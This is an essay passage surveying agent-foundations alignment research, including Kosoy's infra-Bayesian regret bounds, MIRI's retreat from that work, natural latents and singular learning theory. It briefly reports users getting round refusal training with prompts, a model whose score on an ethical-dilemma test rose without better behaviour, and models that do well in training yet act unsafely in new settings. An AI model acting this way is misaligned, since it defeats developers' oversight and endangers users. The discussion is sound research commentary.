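Filan asked in that episode, and again in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), why one could not just average over the set. Someone who averaged the interval to 0.375 would value the bet at 3.75 and would also take the sure 4. The two methods disagree if the sure payment is 3.5. The averager then takes the bet, which pays only 3 on average if the true probability is 0.3. Kosoy answered that averaging turns the set back into a single Bayesian prediction, which guarantees nothing if the world doesn't match it.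 The worst-case value is a lower bound on the bet's average payoff for every probability in the set.

Filan also asked in 2021 how big a problem non-realizability is for alignment. Kosoy said she wanted to understand what happens to a learner under non-realizability, which is deconfusion in MIRI's sense, and that anyone who wants provable alignment will have to deal with it. She added that it is an obstacle to answering other questions, including embedded agency.

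### What the regret bounds guarantee

An agent can use worst-case reasoning to decide what to do once it has the right hypothesis. Kosoy proves regret bounds to show that the agent can find that hypothesis from experience. If the agent faces the same choice T times, its regret is T × V minus the total reward it can expect to collect, where V is the highest average reward that any option guarantees under the true hypothesis. If regret grows only as fast as √T, then ignoring constants it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

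This is a modest standard. In the bet example, V is 4, and an agent that always takes the sure payment has no regret even if the bet is really worth 4.5. But the bound applies to every true hypothesis on the list. If the list also includes the hypothesis that the probability lies between 0.42 and 0.45, and that hypothesis is true, then its V is 4.2 and the agent must eventually learn to take the bet.

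Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that she had such bounds only for toy settings. Her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), proved them for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and the hypotheses have a simple linear form. Appel and Kosoy (2025) developed a general theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (announced as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory"). They defined a quantity that measures how much reward an agent must risk while it still can't tell similar hypotheses apart. How fast this quantity shrinks as the hypotheses become harder to distinguish largely determines whether any algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They also covered tasks with several steps, such as a game that restarts after a fixed number of moves. For these they improved the best earlier bound from T^(2/3) to √T, or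 from about 10,000 to 1,000 after a million games, again ignoring other factors. They did not show that a computer could run the algorithm in a reasonable time.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses that question for the linear problems and gives a fast algorithm that keeps regret near √T. The learner maintains an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of action and average outcome that it has evidence for. It judges each action by its worst outcome, but gives a bad outcome less weight the further it lies from that evidence. It then repeats the action that scores best. The further the results fall from the evidence, the sooner it stops repeating the action and enlarges the ellipsoid. It can do this only about log T times, so the results can't often fall far from the evidence. Kosoy and Pathak had proved most of a weaker T^(2/3)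 bound, and the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T from their notes.

The fast algorithm works only if the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. If the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities, the problem becomes NP-hard. Nobody has a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Several other small changes also make the problem NP-hard. In most of these cases, the agent can't find the best action quickly even if it knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

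Another group, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), built a small working agent. They tested it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* on a choice between two options, one of which usually gives a higher reward. In "risky" worlds, that option also occasionally brings a penalty of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

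| Worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 |

(These are results for Bayesian agents that always take the option with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the shortfall from an agent that knows the true world, which is a stricter standard than Kosoy's.)

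In mostly risky worlds, caution helped a great deal compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly mistaken, but made no difference compared with one that already expected the risk. In mostly safe worlds, caution hurt performance substantially. The designers also had to think of the trap and include it among the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues tested only small problems without multi-step planning, and left open how to scale the method to large sets of hypotheses or neural networks.

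Traps are a problem for the regret bounds too. Kosoy and Pathak's learner assumes the worst within its current picture of the world, but that picture starts out too favourable, and the learner corrects it by trying things. This approach, which they call "optimism in the face of uncertainty", is sensible when each mistake does limited harm and another round follows, but it would be a poor way to find out which actions cause an irreversible catastrophe. Kosoy's funding proposal lists navigating traps among the problems her group is still working on.

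### From a known reward to human values

Both the 2025 and the 2026 paper give the agent its reward function. A proof that an agent learns to collect reward is a proof of alignment only if the reward captures what people want, and Plans A and B both need a mathematical definition of what people want. One commenter on Kosoy's plans could "barely see how this is possible", even with a complete theory of embedded agency, and asked whether she imagined human values were cleanly represented somewhere and people could extract them.

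Kosoy's most developed answer is Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents as a hypothesised method for getting an AI to learn its user's values and act on them without anyone having to write them down. Kosoy told Petillo that the AI would treat a person as a computation that the universe is running. It would work out which computations are running, which of those are agents, and which agent is its user, and then infer what the user wants from the user's reasoning as well as behaviour. It would also treat the user as still learning, perhaps imperfectly, rather than as a perfect planner.

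This makes the commenter's doubt more specific but doesn't remove it. The method needs people's reasoning to determine what they want clearly enough for an AI to act on, even if the brain contains no tidy list of values. If their reasoning doesn't do this, or if the definition is subtly wrong, an algorithm could provably satisfy the definition and still do something terrible. Kosoy herself called the approach semi-formal. Plan C is less vulnerable to this problem because one can recognise and model many kinds of failure without defining everything that people value.

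Physicalist Superimitation also explains why Kosoy did not fully accept Shah's praise for her plans as being directly about the eventual AI system, unlike HRAD. To Shah, HRAD did not seem to contribute directly to any of the three plans. Kosoy agreed that a high-level plan is important for pointing research in the right direction, but she said HRAD was related to her programme, because human values are probably "embedded" to some extent and an AI may need a theory of counterfactuals to translate what its user knows into its own point of view.

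In 2022, Filan asked Kosoy why an AI could not just treat itself as separate from the world as an approximation. She gave the example of someone throwing a towel over the AI's camera. An AI whose hypotheses are all about its own camera might take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because this adds very little to the description of what it sees. A physicist would find the idea absurd, because nothing in physics gives that camera a special role. Kosoy's solution is for the AI to describe the universe from outside and then look for where its own program is running. Physicalist Superimitation uses the same mathematics to look for the user.

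The 2025 paper has a more concrete link to MIRI's work. Appel and Kosoy's method for learning hypotheses imitates a prediction market, in which each hypothesis bets against the current forecast and gains influence if it wins. They took the idea partly from Garrabrant and colleagues' research on logical induction. Soares had said that machine-learning researchers were not supposed to use logical induction, but a few years later it helped produce a regret bound. That supports Kosoy's side of the exchange, although the bound is still a long way from any deployed system.

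Shah was right that Kosoy's plans are about the eventual AI system, but her theorems so far are about much simpler learners. To get from these to Plan A, she still needs fast algorithms for richer problems, a way to handle traps, a definition of human values, and either a theory of deep learning or a replacement for it. That is probably more than two of Shah's levels. Unlike Garrabrant, though, she has a way to find out if she is on the wrong track. The hardness results show that several natural extensions of the linear problem will almost certainly not lead to a practical algorithm unless she finds more structure to exploit.

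## What theory and experiment have delivered so far

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it would put most of its effort into persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. MIRI parted ways with its agent-foundations team at the end of June, and Garrabrant and his colleagues carried on as independent researchers.

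### Too little time, or the wrong approach?

MIRI's stated reason for this was a lack of time, though it can look like a concession to the critics. In autumn 2023, MIRI had asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. The median answer was nine years. MIRI also cited a lack of time when explaining the team's departure. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

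MIRI's January update also quotes an earlier remark by Soares that a research push had "largely failed". He was talking about an engineering-heavy programme that MIRI began in 2017, not about agent foundations, which that programme replaced as MIRI's main focus.

Time can't be the whole explanation, though. MIRI wants a very long halt, and slow research would be a good use of those years. When a commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the team for that reason, someone at MIRI replied that it was open to research that would pay off only after a pause, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The same person thought it was good that the research existed. Soares and Yudkowsky also believe that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment, an objection that applies equally to experimental work.

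In *The Plan* (2021), another theorist, John Wentworth, made the clearest argument that MIRI's approach was wrong. He wrote that MIRI had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions". For example, MIRI treated the problem of agents that copy themselves as a question about a proof system that must prove things about its successor. Wentworth saw such an agent as a simple model of evolution. One could add small copying errors, work out what should happen, and compare the answer with real organisms. He expected a general theory of agents to be easier to find than a theory of one special design, because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data about it. More time would not have answered this objection. Wentworth still thought that MIRI was the best organisation at this sort of work and had begun to move in his direction.

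### Kosoy's decades

Kosoy reached a different conclusion from MIRI. In her 2024 interview with Petillo, she said that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still "multiple decades" away. She thought that policy could at best delay it, and that developing theory was the most important use of the extra time.

AI has moved faster than Kosoy's estimate suggested. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. An AI that can replace programmers can't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but it could do much of the work of building its successors,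 so a gap of decades between the two would be surprising. MIRI's median of about 2032 looks much better than Kosoy's estimate, though she may have changed her mind since then.

If governments enforce a pause, her argument for theory doesn't require decades. Without a pause, the argument is considerably weaker than it was in 2024, because she was counting on having time even if policy failed.

Any comparison of results should also allow for how few people do this work. Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher and received none. At the time, her group consisted of her and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in a year.

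### The exchange under Altair's post

The critics' complaint about results came up again in August 2025, when Alex Altair tried to explain in *Agent foundations* why his field resembles neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science (Altair, 2025). He found it hard even to think of experiments relevant to his work. He compared it to early computer science, since Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose one.

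Nate Showell replied that a better comparison was string theory, whose subject matter makes it impossible to test by experiment. He complained of a "persistent failure" to connect idealised models to real systems, cited the lack of examples as evidence, and invited Altair to supply some. Altair said that Showell had misunderstood the aim, which was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that most researchers in the field do not work by imagining ideal superintelligences. But he had no predictions to offer. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that after a little over three years he did not yet have a theory, and that it might take a few more.

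An anonymous critic made the stronger argument that a theory of agents should explain something about humans or today's language models, since both are somewhat agentic and experiments on the models are cheap. If it can't, the critic saw little reason to expect it to be right about the first dangerous AI. A commenter called aysja answered with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's on relativity and Turing's on computation, and pointed out that most experiments also produce nothing useful. The critic replied that scientists could trust such theories only because they later tested them.

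I think the critic had the stronger argument, and Turing's case supports Altair's less than it seems to. Altair believed that Turing was trying to help people build better computers, but two commenters pointed out that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical use came later. So the example shows that abstract work can turn out to be useful, but not that people can choose it for its usefulness.

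Only Cole Wyeth offered a result. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at continuing sequences produced by randomly chosen programs. The task comes from Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that Dewey thought had no practical application. The models had no special training for it and had to infer each pattern from the sequence they were given. Wyeth reported that they did reasonably well, and also mentioned work by Peter Bloem in which training on similar sequences made a model better at predicting ordinary text. He called the connection "very loose". Wyeth's result is a successful prediction about real systems, which is more than Dewey could find in 2017. But it doesn't address Dewey's doubt that describing a network as a rough version of Solomonoff induction would help anyone see how the network might fail.

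### A theory that experimenters can use

Kosoy agrees that theory and experiment rarely meet in alignment research. She told Petillo that her own work had little connection to experiments, though she hoped to set up an experimental group. She named one exception, singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's errors affects what it learns.

A network usually has many settings that fit its training data about equally well. The theory considers a learner that weighs up all of them, and predicts that it will favour solutions surrounded by many others that are nearly as good. Take a made-up network with a single adjustable number, w. In one version its error is w², and in the other it is w⁴. Both are perfect at w = 0, but they differ in how much room there is nearby:

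| Largest error allowed | Width of the acceptable range if error is w² | Width if error is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The flatter solution is ten times as wide as the sharper one under the first error limit and a hundred times as wide under the stricter limit. More data has the same effect as a stricter limit, so it strengthens the learner's preference for the flatter solution. Each width is proportional to the allowed error raised to a power, which is 1/2 for the sharper solution and 1/4 for the flatter one. This power is called the learning coefficient, and it measures a solution's effective complexity. Researchers can estimate it for a real network and track it during training, so theorists and experimenters can both use it.

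This matters for safety because a network may have learned something other than what its developers intended. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. A theory of which solutions training favours might help predict when that will happen.

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, called singular learning theory, or something like it, "probably a necessary foundational tool" for understanding what networks represent. One reader disagreed, because real training changes a network in small steps, using only information about nearby settings, rather than comparing all possible settings. Suppose a solution has 30 parts and each part doubles the time needed to find it by chance. If the parts are useless until all 30 are in place, the search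 takes about 2³⁰ steps, or a billion. If the network can learn them in three useful groups of ten, it takes about 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,000.

The reader's real example was the parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are switched on. Finding some of those inputs doesn't help without the rest, so ordinary training takes impractically long when there are many. A learner that could weigh every setting would not have this difficulty. Anyone can train a network on the problem and see that the simplest version of the theory leaves out something important.

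This is a point in Shah's favour. The theory that experimenters can use describes learning systems like those in use more closely than a theory of ideal agents does. Researchers cannot yet use it to determine what a network is trying to do.

### Wentworth's forecast

Wentworth's own research starts further from neural networks, but he intends to apply it to them, and he said in 2021 what he expected to achieve. He studies natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarising the world are useful to almost any mind. If an AI uses the same summaries as people, researchers have a better chance of finding and understanding its concepts.

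His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so after a short time nobody can predict much from their starting positions. Even for a superintelligence or an alien, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box would remain useful for prediction.

Wentworth's main result concerns "natural latents". Roughly, a quantity is a natural latent if one can work it out from any of several parts of a system and if, once one knows it, the parts give no further information about each other. Such a quantity captures all the information that the parts share. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions. After a thousand tosses, either half of the record gives a good estimate of the bias, and someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half by looking at the first.

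In 2021 he gave his plan for alignment a better than even chance of working in time. He hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions within about a year, and expected a workable paradigm for the field in about five. By the end of 2025 he could reasonably describe natural latents as a first rigorous piece of the theory, but he was still looking for the next one and called the search "wide open". He did not know, for example, how to get from the right variables to the laws that connect them. Some readers doubted that he was close. One thought he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, when he should have studied many particular concepts first.

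The five years have passed, and the paradigm has not arrived. The missed forecast doesn't refute the theory, but it counts against relying on the theory to be ready in time, which was Shah's original doubt about MIRI.

### Gliders

Experimental work has produced much more that developers can use than theory has, but Kosoy and Wentworth both argue that its successes may not last. Kosoy argues that researchers can measure a trend in today's models and extend it, but without a theory they can't tell whether the trend will suddenly change in more capable ones. Developers may also switch to a different algorithm, which would make the old measurements irrelevant. She fears that developers will correct their predictions one step at a time and fail to foresee an abrupt failure several steps ahead.

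Wentworth argues that people do not understand alignment well enough to know whether an improved score means an improved system. Similarly, an engineer could keep increasing the range of a glider and never get any closer to the Moon. He wants researchers to use experiments to understand things like abstraction, and to worry less about raising scores on some proxy for alignment. He notes that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

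Suppose developers train a model on cases much like those in a test of ethical dilemmas. Its score improves, but it behaves no better in situations the test doesn't cover. This would match Wentworth's glider example almost exactly.

They then found that training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. To discover this, the researchers needed a second measure, the audits, that was harder to satisfy by accident than the first, but they did not need a theory of agents. So Wentworth is right that improving a score can be worthless, but wrong if he means that experimenters can't tell when it is.

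Kosoy's point is harder to answer. She told Petillo that companies were training language models not to give out dangerous information, and that users easily found prompts that got round the training. She expects developers to keep patching such problems until they meet one they don't catch in time or don't know how to fix. She also argued that an AI able to defend people against dangerous AI would have to plan and model the world better than humans do, which is far from anything a model learns by imitating human writing. Developers can check whether training carries over to situations they can test safely, but not whether it carries over to a model much more capable than any they have, or to a situation in which the first failure would be a disaster.

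This is a good reason to want a theory of how training generalises, but a much weaker argument for the theories that alignment theorists have been working on. Developers cannot yet use infra-Bayesianism or natural latents to predict whether a particular kind of training will carry over to a new situation. Singular learning theory at least addresses the right question, but it has not produced an answer either.

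### When AI writes the proofs

If theory is valuable but too slow, AI might speed it up. One commenter on MIRI's split with Garrabrant's team wanted the research to continue partly so that it would be ready if AI became able to help with it. That seems to be happening now, as GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's regret bounds from their notes.

Wentworth wrote in 2025 that if time is short, theorists will have to hand some of the work to AI, but that human understanding will probably remain the main bottleneck. Somebody still has to tell real progress from "slop", his word for output that only looks like progress. He therefore planned to keep working on foundations until very late.

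The regret bound is a good example of what AI can take over. Kosoy and Pathak had already decided what counted as regret, which problems to study and what a better result would look like. Anyone with the right training, or a proof-checking program, can then check whether a proof establishes the better bound. An AI could also propose a hundred definitions of an agent or of human values, but a proof checker cannot determine whether any of them captures what people mean.

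Machines that prove theorems will therefore help some researchers more than others. Kosoy has many well-posed problems, including the search for fast algorithms, so her path could become much shorter. Such a machine would help Altair less because he is still trying to work out what his theorems should be about. Garrabrant's open problems are mostly mathematical, but a proof would not answer the reader's question about what a scientist could conclude from learning that one thing comes "before" another.

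Faster proofs should still help somewhat with choosing definitions. Mathematicians often discover that a definition is bad by proving something absurd from it, or by finding that nothing interesting follows. If that takes an afternoon instead of a year, a theorist can try many more definitions.

But AI also speeds up AI development. Theorists gain ground only if AI speeds up their work more than the work of AI companies, and those companies can test a new model far more easily than a theorist can test a definition of human values.
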